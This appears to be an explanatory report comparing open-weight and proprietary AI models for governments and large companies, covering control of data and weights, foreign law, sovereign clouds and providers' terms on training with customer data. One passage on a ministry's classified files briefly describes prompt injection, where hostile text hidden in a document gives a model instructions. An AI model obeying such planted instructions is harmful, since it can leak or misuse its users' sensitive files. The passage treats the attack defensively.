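# Open-weight or proprietary AI models for governments and large enterprises: control of data, control of weights and the capability gap

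## The choice between open-weight and proprietary models

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the finished model as a file that anyone may download and run. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the file and sells access to it over the internet. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are proprietary; Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Amazon's Ergo are open-weight. Governments and large companies can use either kind for work on software, contracts or questions from the public, but for some years they had little reason to compare them. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, writes that companies as a rule picked the best frontier model (the frontier is the best capability available at a given date), sent it every prompt and paid what the developer charged. Cheaper and much stronger open-weight models ended that habit in 2026,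 and AI vendors now argue publicly over which kind a careful customer should rely on.

### Weights, tokens and what the customer receives

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them to text. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2.22 terabytes, and Amazon also offers versions with rounded weights, the smallest of which takes up 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Anyone with one of these files and enough hardware can run the model.

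Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Later rounds reward good answers and successful work on tasks. Inference, the everyday use of the finished model, runs a prompt through the weights to produce a reply without changing them. Answering a customer's question therefore does not add the customer's secrets to the model. The provider would have to keep the prompt and use it in a later round of training, so arguments about data are often about storage and contract terms.

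Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as an agency's past decisions or a company's own code, and produces a new set of weights. Anyone who has the original weights can try this if the licence allows it. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its latest model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports that Amazon charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written for Ergo. At that price, reading a 3,000-word contract and writing a 300-word summary costs about half a cent. For longer work, Amazon (2026) reports an average cost of $1.41 per task on its own software-engineering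 test, about 270 times as much.

A customer that rents a proprietary model receives an account and an address to which its software sends prompts (an application programming interface, or API). The provider runs the model on its own machines and does not share the weights, so the customer has a contract but no copy of the model.

A customer that downloads an open-weight model can run it without sending prompts to the developer. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, offers the files for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, along with Moonshot's own licence and a few commands that start a server on the customer's machine. The server accepts prompts in the format OpenAI's service uses, so software written for a rented model should need little change. But the customer takes on work that a provider would otherwise do. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See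 Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon holds customers who run or fine-tune Ergo themselves responsible for evaluating it, protecting the data that passes through it and putting suitable controls around it.

Many organisations use an open-weight model that a cloud company runs for them, rather than renting a proprietary model or running a downloaded one themselves. Amazon alone hosts more than 100 open-weight models on Bedrock, its AI service. These customers still send their prompts to an outside company. The label "open-weight" describes what the developer publishes, so a buyer can't tell from it where the data goes. Unlike subscribers to GPT or Claude, however, these customers can take the same weights to another host or run them in house.

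### Open weights and open source

Vendors often call open-weight models open source, but most of these models don't qualify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes the two terms by what the developer releases. An open-weight release includes only the weights, while an open-source release also includes the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must disclose where the data came from, how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain any of it that is public or for sale.

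The definition does not require developers to publish the training data itself. European copyright exceptions, for instance, let developers train on protected texts but not redistribute them, and a rule requiring publication would rule out any open-source model trained on medical records, as All Things Open explains.

The well-known models fail even this softer requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Some less famous developers do much better. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code together, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) place the Swiss model Apertus and Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, near the top of their index of openness in AI. They treat openness as a matter of degree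 and call the weights "the most inscrutable component" of a model. These fully open models have the drawback of being small, however. The Apertus model in the index has 70 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has forty times as many.

With weights alone, an organisation can run, test and fine-tune a model and keep it indefinitely, which covers most of what people want when they ask for control. But it cannot see what data the model was trained on or rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* objects that the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone downstream, who may be unable to audit or repair them fully. This matters most when a buyer has to decide whether to trust the weights at all. Fortune (2026) reports that demand for transparency about training data is particularly strong in healthcare, government and humanitarian work.

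### The releases that made the choice a real one

Meta released the first LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that allowed commercial use, so companies could build on a capable model without asking permission, though the best proprietary models remained well ahead. *AI Openness* (2026), a history by OpenUK, a British non-profit that promotes open technology, starts with Llama 2 but states that the model was never open source.

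DeepSeek-R1, released by a Chinese company in January 2025, changed opinions of open-weight models. It was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had begun to sell models of that type only the previous autumn. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the work, and within months Amazon offered it on its own cloud.

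OpenAI followed in August 2025 with the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 more than five years earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* recalls. Both gpt-oss models were small, and OpenAI kept its strongest models proprietary. The larger gpt-oss model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller on a device with 16, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had gpt-oss on their clouds within days, as AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025) recounts. These were the first OpenAI models Amazon had offered.

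By 2026 the leading open-weight developers were Chinese. UC Today reports that in February Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as the largest open-weight language model available, and later released the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August. In early November Moonshot released a further-trained version of K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, and that Huawei has announced support for running it on its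 AI systems.

Every 2026 release on Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models came from China, which left Western ministries and banks with an awkward decision. Amazon aimed Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, at these customers. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's models and chips, said that customers worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply had asked for a competitive open model from an American provider. He conceded that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest proprietary models, but called it close.

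### Who publishes weights and what they gain

Giving a model away earns little directly. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on Mozilla's data, estimates that open models account for 20% of usage by tokens but 4% of revenue. Mozilla puts their usage at roughly a third, with the same share of revenue. A company that spends heavily on training a model and then publishes the weights must therefore expect to make its money elsewhere.

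Moonshot makes some of its money by selling its own service before it releases the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately through the company's apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave Moonshot nearly two weeks as the only seller. Its licence for Kimi K3 also requires companies that run the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass a $20 million threshold, which makes it harder for large rivals to undercut Moonshot with its own model. Chinese developers also have state backing. UC Today reports Mozilla's view that these releases are deliberate industrial policy, under a State Council directive that promotes open weights as a way to win users worldwide.

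Amazon, which sells computing, tuned Ergo for its own Trainium chips, and the speeds it advertises apply to those chips. TechCrunch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it unclear how easily customers could initially run the model elsewhere. Many of those who like the idea of an open model will in practice pay Amazon to run it. Nvidia also stands to gain from open models, since organisations that run their own have to buy or rent chips. It publishes the Nemotron models along with much of their training data, and in September 2026 it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face.

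Lambert explains Meta's releases through business strategy, since a company profits when products that complement its main one become cheap. Meta's main product is advertising, and its free models also weaken firms that depend on selling models. OpenAI released gpt-oss defensively, to compete with Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen for developers who wanted weights, while still selling its best models. Public and non-profit groups such as Ai2 and the Swiss consortium publish for research and independence from vendors, and they release the most.

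### The dispute and the interests behind it

Customers and vendors disagree about three things. The first is who controls the data, meaning who can read, keep or learn from the prompts and documents an organisation sends to a model. The second is who controls the weights, which determines whether an outsider can withdraw, alter or reprice a model the organisation depends on. The third is whether open-weight models are good enough, since control over a model is worth little if the model cannot do the job. An organisation may worry about some of these and not others. It may trust a provider's promises about data but still fear losing access to the model, or it may have to keep its data on its own systems and find that an open-weight model is good enough for its work.

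Almost everyone who has taken a public position on this choice sells something that depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to proprietary models, and say that they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Palantir sells software that governments and companies use to deploy AI. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has accused the labs of charging too much and of leaving it unclear how they will protect customers' intellectual property. Palantir trains no frontier models, but Axios points out that it both works with OpenAI and Anthropic and competes with them to be the platform on which customers deploy AI. A customer that owned its model's weights would still need such a platform.

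Microsoft has also urged customers to own their models. It sells cloud computing, hosts open-weight models on its cloud, and was OpenAI's primary cloud partner for years. Google sells Gemini, publishes the smaller Gemma models and hosts other developers' weights. Amazon earns revenue from its Bedrock service whichever model a customer picks, and it has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*.

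Amazon's advice has varied with the product. While promoting Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of its Nova models, Amazon warned that customers who kept training an open-weight model without its original training data risked damaging basic abilities such as following instructions. It now recommends Ergo partly because customers can adapt it with their own data. The warning may well be right, so a buyer of Ergo should test for that damage.

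Advisers, data providers and advocates also have an interest in which models organisations choose. Deloitte opened a practice in September 2026 to build applications on open-weight models. Much of the evidence on how fast organisations are adopting these models comes from OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks, which sell the gateways that carry the traffic and have data only on their own customers. Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative campaign for openness, and Lambert, who helped to build the Olmo models, tells his students why he did so.

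## Deciding what the organisation needs to control

Vendors of both open-weight and proprietary AI models promise customers "sovereignty". Some mean a data centre in the customer's country, while others mean a contract clause about data storage, a model trained on the national language or a downloaded copy of the weights. A buyer who asks only for sovereignty may pay for control it cares little about and not get the control it needs.

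Existing definitions divide the idea differently. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report to the French Senate on a bill about public cloud contracts, lists three parts: control of the data, reliable organisations to process it, and suppliers that no foreign state can force to cut off French users. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which explains how the information company Thomson Reuters built its own model on open weights, lists five parts, including governance and control over costs. An organisation choosing how to run a model can ask more practical questions: who sees the data, who holds the weights, who operates the machines, whose law applies, and who owns what the model learns from the organisation's work. The answers can differ within a single contract.

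### Five kinds of control

An organisation controls its data if it decides who can read the prompts, the attached documents and the replies. Encryption protects stored files, but an ordinary model can't work on an encrypted prompt, so the machine that runs the model has to decrypt the text first. Some processors can hide the decrypted text from the machine's operator, a technique called confidential computing. Otherwise the customer relies on the operator's rules about who may read the text and how long to keep it.

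An organisation that holds a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the supplier later decides, but whoever operates the machines installs updates, manages administrators' accounts and can switch the service off. If a bank copies Ergo into its Amazon cloud account, the bank holds the weights, but Amazon still runs the building, the servers and much of the software the model runs on.

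The law that applies to data depends partly on where the data is and where the companies handling it are based. A court may order a provider to hand over a customer's data, and a government may order the provider to stop serving that customer.

Fine-tuning a model also puts some of the organisation's expertise into the resulting weights. John Mao of Vast Data, which sells storage for AI systems, says in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* that enterprises can keep the results as their own intellectual property if they start from an open-weight model. He says this is harder with a closed one. A fine-tuned proprietary model normally stays on the provider's platform, so a customer that leaves can no longer use it. The contract determines whether the provider may also train its own models on the customer's prompts.

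### Six ways to run a model

Under the usual terms, control divides as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who holds the weights | Who operates the machines | Whose law applies | Who owns what the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer or its cloud supplier | Customer's country and developer's | Developer keeps any fine-tuned version; the contract limits its use |
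| The same model through a cloud platform | Customer and cloud company; sometimes the developer | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company | Customer's country and cloud company's | Fine-tuned version stays on the platform |
| Hosted open-weight service | Customer and host | Host; customer can download a copy | Host | Customer's country and host's | Customer, if the host lets it export the fine-tuned weights |
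| Open weights in the customer's cloud account | Customer; cloud company unless technical barriers prevent it | Customer | Customer runs the model, cloud company the machines | Customer's country and cloud company's | Customer |
| Open weights on the customer's own or air-gapped hardware | Customer | Customer | Customer | Countries where the customer operates | Customer |
| Proprietary weights on the customer's premises or in a classified cloud | Customer, and any vendor staff with access | Developer, though a copy sits on site | Customer, local partner or vendor | Customer's country, and the vendor's for licences and support | Customer keeps its data, but can use a customised model only under licence |

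Moving from the developer's service to a cloud platform changes which company handles the prompts, and may suit a customer that already trusts its cloud provider. The customer still does not get the model's weights.

For a hosted open-weight service, the host's nationality matters more than the model's. Prompts sent to Kimi through Moonshot's own service go to a Chinese company, and Richard notes that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to support the country's intelligence services. If the same weights run on a French server, no Chinese company receives the prompts, although that doesn't prove the weights are safe.

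Customers often treat a rented cloud account as private, and cloud companies build barriers to keep their own staff out of customers' data. Julien Lépine of Amazon Web Services (AWS) told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that its Nitro hardware prevents any AWS operator from reaching customers' data, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). That may be enough for a bank worried about an administrator looking at its data. But the customer still has to trust Amazon's design, and Amazon could close the account.

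Only open weights on the customer's own hardware give it the best position in every column. They also leave it with all the work.

### Which developers install proprietary models

Google offers the clearest alternative for a customer that wants to run a proprietary model on its own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run this way. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes an air-gapped version that runs on hardware Google supplies and a connected version that runs on the customer's hardware, with Google managing the software over the connection. In April 2026 Google added its latest Gemini Flash models to the connected version as a preview. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a buyer should check which Gemini models it can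 install. Google Cloud states that the American government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable product when Google launched its own. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that it was unclear whether either company had an incentive to build one. American agencies can instead use the two companies' models for classified work through government clouds run by Microsoft and Amazon. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the French inquiry that customers can use Microsoft's products, including AI models, in fully disconnected environments, but a buyer would have to ask which models this covers.

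An installed proprietary model gives the customer good control over its data but little control over its future use of the model. Google can't read prompts on a machine with no outside connection, and can't easily switch the machine off remotely. But the customer can't move the weights to another supplier's hardware, and it needs Google for new versions, repairs and the licence.

### Data residency and foreign law

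Many providers let customers choose the country where their data is stored and processed. This is data residency, and it helps with practical needs such as meeting a local storage rule. It doesn't determine data sovereignty, which depends on who can order the provider to hand over the data.

The central rule of the American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States (FindLaw, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). If an American company processes and stores a French agency's prompts in Paris, American investigators with a warrant can order the company to produce them, because it controls the server. If the company has kept nothing, it has little to produce, which is one reason to read its storage rules.

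Richard explains that officials seeking data under the Act need a warrant from a judge, who must have reasonable grounds to think that the data holds evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. Richard reads the Act broadly, as also covering foreign subsidiaries of American companies and non-American companies with American customers. The text in the US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act* (2019) acknowledges that such orders could conflict with foreign law and proposes agreements between governments to resolve the conflict. European data protection law recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, so a provider may have to disobey one government to obey another.

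On 10 June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without explicit French agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the statement "If we are compelled, we provide the data" from the same hearing.

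De Bilbao testified in 2026 that Microsoft contests requests in court and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. An AWS representative said that AWS had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to a request. Neither statement contradicts Carniaux. A clean record is good evidence that disclosure is unlikely, but it does not meet the needs of a ministry that requires disclosure to be legally impossible.

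Intelligence requests are harder to assess. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American providers without an individual warrant. A Google representative told the inquiry that American rules allow the company to publish only rough ranges for these requests, such as 0 to 500.

Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting data and holding the keys themselves. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers encryption alone inadequate, partly because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud as well. A customer that keeps them elsewhere still has to give the model readable text, unless it uses confidential computing. The French government therefore requires particularly sensitive state data to be kept with a host that is not subject to foreign law. ANSSI certifies such hosts under a standard called SecNumCloud. Richard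 cites an estimate that certified services cost 25 to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones.

This is a reason to be selective, since most official data would not interest a foreign government. Using an American provider for personal data is not in itself illegal in Europe, because the European Commission allows transfers to certified American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. However, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements of this kind, in 2015 and 2020.

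### What sovereign clouds change

Cloud companies have responded to these worries with many products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys them for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The researchers searched public announcements by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and counted only initiatives that the companies presented as sovereignty. For instance, a sale of Nvidia chips to a national data centre counted only if Nvidia or its partner called the result an "AI factory". By June 2026 they had found AI factories in 25 countries, and 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for national governments. They also looked, more selectively, at smaller companies around the world.

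The survey sorts sovereign clouds into three tiers. In the lowest, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds software controls, such as limits on where processing happens or encryption keys held by the customer. Microsoft and AWS also promise to compensate customers for unlawful disclosures and to fight orders to suspend European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that American jurisdiction remains, which seems right, since the companies would have little reason to make them otherwise.

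The middle tier puts a local organisation in charge of the machines. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's technology, and Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to do the same with Microsoft's. AWS, by contrast, owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents. AWS told the French inquiry that this cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But it offers weaker protection against American orders than S3NS does, because an American company owns it.

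Top-tier clouds are disconnected from the vendor's global network and mostly serve defence and intelligence agencies. Meinhardt and colleagues could not map many of these clouds because of secrecy, and they mention doubts about how isolated some really are.

Their main finding is that these products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them. A country that builds on Nvidia's whole system would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to another chipmaker. A country that signs with OpenAI can use its models locally but cannot inspect or change them. OpenAI has also shelved its data centre project in Britain, which was part of the country's plans for sovereign AI. The smaller companies depend on foreign suppliers too, usually for chips and often for the model.

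The survey shows what vendors offer but included no tests of whether the controls work. Its home institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google, though the conclusion does not favour any of these companies. The finding is also less damning than it may sound. A French hospital that moves from Microsoft's cloud to Bleu still needs Microsoft's software, but a French company now holds its records, which is useful if the hospital's main worry was American warrants.

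### What open weights leave dependent

Supporters of open weights often compare using them to owning a home instead of renting one. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, makes this comparison in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) and argues that ownership frees customers from a supplier who can change the terms. This is true of the model but not of everything needed to run it.

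The weights are useless without suitable chips, which most countries import. Nvidia dominates the supply, and American export controls have delayed deliveries, including those for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. An organisation that rents its chips also depends on a cloud company. Chen and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about open weights, count hardware among the things Thomson Reuters still depends on. They also concede that they have no control over the data that the Chinese company Alibaba used to train the Qwen model they started from.

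Servers also need ordinary software, and many public bodies gave up control of it long ago. A second French parliamentary document, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026), records an inquiry's finding that French administrations depend almost everywhere on Microsoft, VMware and Oracle. A ministry could run an open-weight model on its own servers and still need an American company's software to manage them or store its documents.

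Holding a model's weights also does not give an organisation a right to the next version. In July 2026, China's commerce ministry was reportedly considering export controls on model weights, according to Fierce Network. Such controls would stop foreign customers from downloading new Chinese models but still let them pay for access over the internet. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year.

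These dependencies disrupt work more slowly than the loss of a rented model. A customer whose provider closes its account may have to stop work that day, but a customer that can't buy more chips or download the next Kimi model can carry on with what it has while it looks for a replacement.

### A ministry with three kinds of documents

A French ministry might want to use AI on published guidance, citizens' personal records and classified files. The guidance is already public, so the ministry has little reason to care who reads it or which country's courts could demand it. For the guidance, it can choose the developer's own service or any other arrangement in the table, based on quality and price. If a public website came to depend on the model, control of the weights would matter too, because the ministry would need a substitute ready in case it lost access.

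Personal records require more care about data and law. A data centre in Paris would not be enough if an American company ran it, and French rules require a protected host for the most sensitive records. The ministry could run an open-weight model on a certified cloud or on its own machines. According to Richard, the interior and finance ministries already operate clouds, and the foreign ministry runs two data centres in Paris and Nantes. A proprietary model on S3NS might also qualify, but the ministry would have to check that S3NS's certificate covers the particular AI product. The certificate covers infrastructure, platforms and containers but not finished software services.

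If the ministry fine-tuned a model on past cases, it would want to keep the resulting weights. It would also have to guard them as carefully as the case records, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training examples.

France's health data platform shows the risk of choosing a host for speed. According to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the state put the platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019 because it was available immediately, while a French alternative would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but the data was still there six years after the launch. The senators expected the move to cost far more than using a protected host from the start.

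For classified files the ministry also needs to control the machines, so only two rows of the table are suitable. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped systems in sensitive work because cloud models can expose data and are open to prompt injection, in which hostile text hidden in a document gives the model instructions. An air gap does not stop the model from following such instructions, but the model has no outside connection through which to send the files. Open weights on isolated hardware would give the ministry the most control. Air-gapped Gemini might give it a stronger model, but the ministry would rely on an American company for sealed equipment and updates.

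The ministry would also have to keep the three systems separate. An assistant that searches all the files at once may put a classified paragraph into a prompt about public guidance, so it has to run on the classified system even if most of the questions people ask it are harmless.

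## Checking whether a provider trains on customer data

In July 2026 the heads of Palantir and Microsoft both warned that customers were teaching the leading AI labs how their businesses work, despite the labs' promise not to train on business data without permission. A customer can't see what happens to its prompts on a provider's machines, so it has to judge that promise from the contract and any other evidence it can find.

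### What Karp and Nadella allege

In a television interview on 1 July about Palantir's partnership with Nvidia, Alex Karp spent much of the time attacking OpenAI and Anthropic. In CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), he describes his customers as "livid" at paying for tokens that create no value while the labs are "stealing the weights and alpha of my business". Alpha is an investors' word for returns above the market's, and Karp uses it to mean the know-how that gives a company its edge. He wanted customers to be able to ask who owns the data, where the provider caches it and whether the provider plans to enter their business. He accepted that a proprietary model could be safe to use if the provider answered these questions properly.

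Palantir followed with a nine-point manifesto. The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* reports that one point was "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate". In a paraphrase by Artefact, a consultancy, fine-tuned weights are distilled institutional memory, and a company that gives them up passes its advantage to someone else. This is a fair point about fine-tuned models, but a customer that only sends prompts to GPT has no weights of its own that OpenAI could take.

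Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a more careful argument in "The Reverse Information Paradox", an essay posted on X on 12 July and described in PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed that people who sell information often have to reveal it first, which leaves the buyer little reason to pay. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer is the one who has to reveal information, because a model becomes useful only once the customer has given it proprietary knowledge. In Nolan (2026), *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, he says that models learn from "exhaust", meaning prompts, the tools that agents use and above all users' corrections: "Every correction is distilled into institutional know-how."

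Customers' corrections to a model's output would make very good training data. For example, if a model drafts an insurer's decision on a claim and an experienced adjuster rewrites it, the two versions show both a mistake and how an expert fixes it. If the provider kept thousands of such pairs and trained on them, it could sell a better claims model to the insurer's rivals without revealing any claims, and the insurer might never notice.

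Nolan points out that Microsoft offers the private cloud environments and model-switching software that Nadella recommends. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* reports that Palantir's shares rose about 9% on the day of Karp's interview.

### What the business contracts promise

The labs made their clearest statements about training on customer data in announcements about data storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that "enterprise customer data is not used to train our models" without the customer's explicit agreement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also covers the past, stating that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

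Contracts are easier to enforce than announcements. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement lets the company use "Customer Content" to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Customer Content includes both what the customer and its users send and the output the services generate from it. OpenAI may not use this content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. A newer version took effect in January 2026. It covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business, among other products, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

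Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services" and define Customer Content as inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add that Customer Content includes files a customer supplies for fine-tuning.

These definitions cover most of what Nadella calls exhaust. A correction the adjuster types into the chat is an input. When an agent looks something up in the insurer's files, its request is an output and the text it gets back is an input. By default, neither company may train on any of these inputs or outputs.

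OpenAI's terms for American government buyers, which the government approved in April 2026, define "System Data" as account details, metadata and usage statistics that contain no customer content. OpenAI uses this data to run the service. Usage records like these might show that a bank's agents make ten thousand requests every night, but not what the requests are about. A product team would find that useful, but much less useful than the corrections.

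Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI pose*, writes that the leading vendors all have policies against training on enterprise customers' data without an opt-in. OpenAI's agreement still lets it use content to prevent abuse, and Anthropic may review inputs and outputs for safety for certain models, so Kahn overstates the protection when he adds that these policies give vendors no direct access to prompts. Customers of Google or Microsoft should check their contracts for the definition of customer content, the ban on training and the exceptions to it.

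Kahn notes that most large enterprises reach these models through a cloud platform. Anthropic states that it has no access to customers' prompts or replies on Amazon's and Google's platforms, except with those same models. The customer then relies mainly on the cloud company's promises.

### Settings and accounts that allow training

Customers can join Anthropic's Development Partner Program by switching on a setting. Anthropic may then use whatever they submit, including to train models. A buyer should find out who controls that setting, because whoever does can permit uses of data that the buyer's lawyers negotiated to prevent.

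Feedback can also give a provider rights to use customer data. OpenAI's agreement gives it the right to "use and exploit" feedback "without restriction or compensation". Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, and its terms for American government buyers let the company use feedback without obligation to the customer. OpenAI defines feedback only as any feedback about its services. If the adjuster marks a reply as bad and explains what the right decision would have been, the explanation could therefore be both protected content and feedback that OpenAI can use freely. The safest course is to turn off feedback buttons where possible, or to get the provider to agree that feedback never includes the customer's own material.

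OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain some less obvious exceptions and override the main agreement where the two conflict. A user who shares a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that can include uploaded material, grants OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, copy and modify its contents. The licence applies to sharing "with others" and has no exception for colleagues. It does not mention training, and a customer could argue that the main agreement's ban on training still applies. But an employee who shares a GPT containing the claims manual could cause that dispute by accident. The business agreement also doesn't cover employees' use of OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, even if they sign in with a work account.

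Consumer accounts have much weaker terms. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows training on conversations unless the user opts out. Even then, Anthropic may use conversations that are flagged for safety review or reported by the user. A company with an excellent contract can therefore still lose control of a document when an employee pastes it into a private account. For many organisations this is probably a greater risk than anything in the business terms, and it is easier to fix, by giving employees an approved account and blocking the others.

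### The InstructGPT precedent

OpenAI has trained on API customers' prompts before. InstructGPT, a model it released in 2022 that led to ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions partly from prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's attempts at others, and OpenAI trained on the results. The company had told Playground users that it might do this, and it left out prompts from customers' finished products. OpenAI's use of these prompts shows that real customers' requests are valuable enough for a lab to collect.

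OpenAI changed its default for API content in March 2023. In its terms of 14 March, OpenAI (2023) stated that it did not use API content to develop or improve its services, but it reserved the right to use content from its other services. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) from that August barred the company from using customers' content to develop or improve its services, without exception. OpenAI later added an exception for customers who explicitly agree.

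OpenAI could change its terms again. Under the May 2025 agreement, it must give at least thirty days' notice of changes it considers material, and customers accept them by continuing to use the service. Changes generally do not affect order forms both sides have already signed, so a customer with a signed order form has better protection than one that clicked "I agree" online.

### Hidden reasoning

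Providers usually hide the full text of a reasoning model's intermediate steps from customers but charge for the tokens. Adam Fish, who runs the data-platform company Ditto, argues in *Alex Karp was right* (2026) that the contracts leave this text unprotected, even though it can draw on a client's confidential data. OpenAI's ban on training and its ownership clause both refer to "Input" and "Output". If the hidden reasoning is neither, in his view, OpenAI is free to train on it. He sees the same problem at Anthropic, which returns the raw reasoning in encrypted form that only Anthropic can decode.

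Fish quotes the agreement as it stood in August 2026, and he is right that its wording is unclear. Hidden reasoning might count as Output, because the service produces it from the Input. But under the May 2025 agreement, customers "provide Input and receive Output", and they never receive the hidden reasoning. Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs", which fits hidden reasoning even less well.

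Other terms in OpenAI's agreement make the gap much smaller than Fish suggests. If the model copies figures from the forecast into its reasoning, training on that reasoning also means using the forecast, which is Input. A confidentiality clause, which Fish does not discuss, also covers any business information from the customer that OpenAI should reasonably understand to be confidential. OpenAI may use such information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement, and training the next model does neither. Under such a clause, the consultant in Fish's example could keep the notebook but could not use the client's figures for anyone else.

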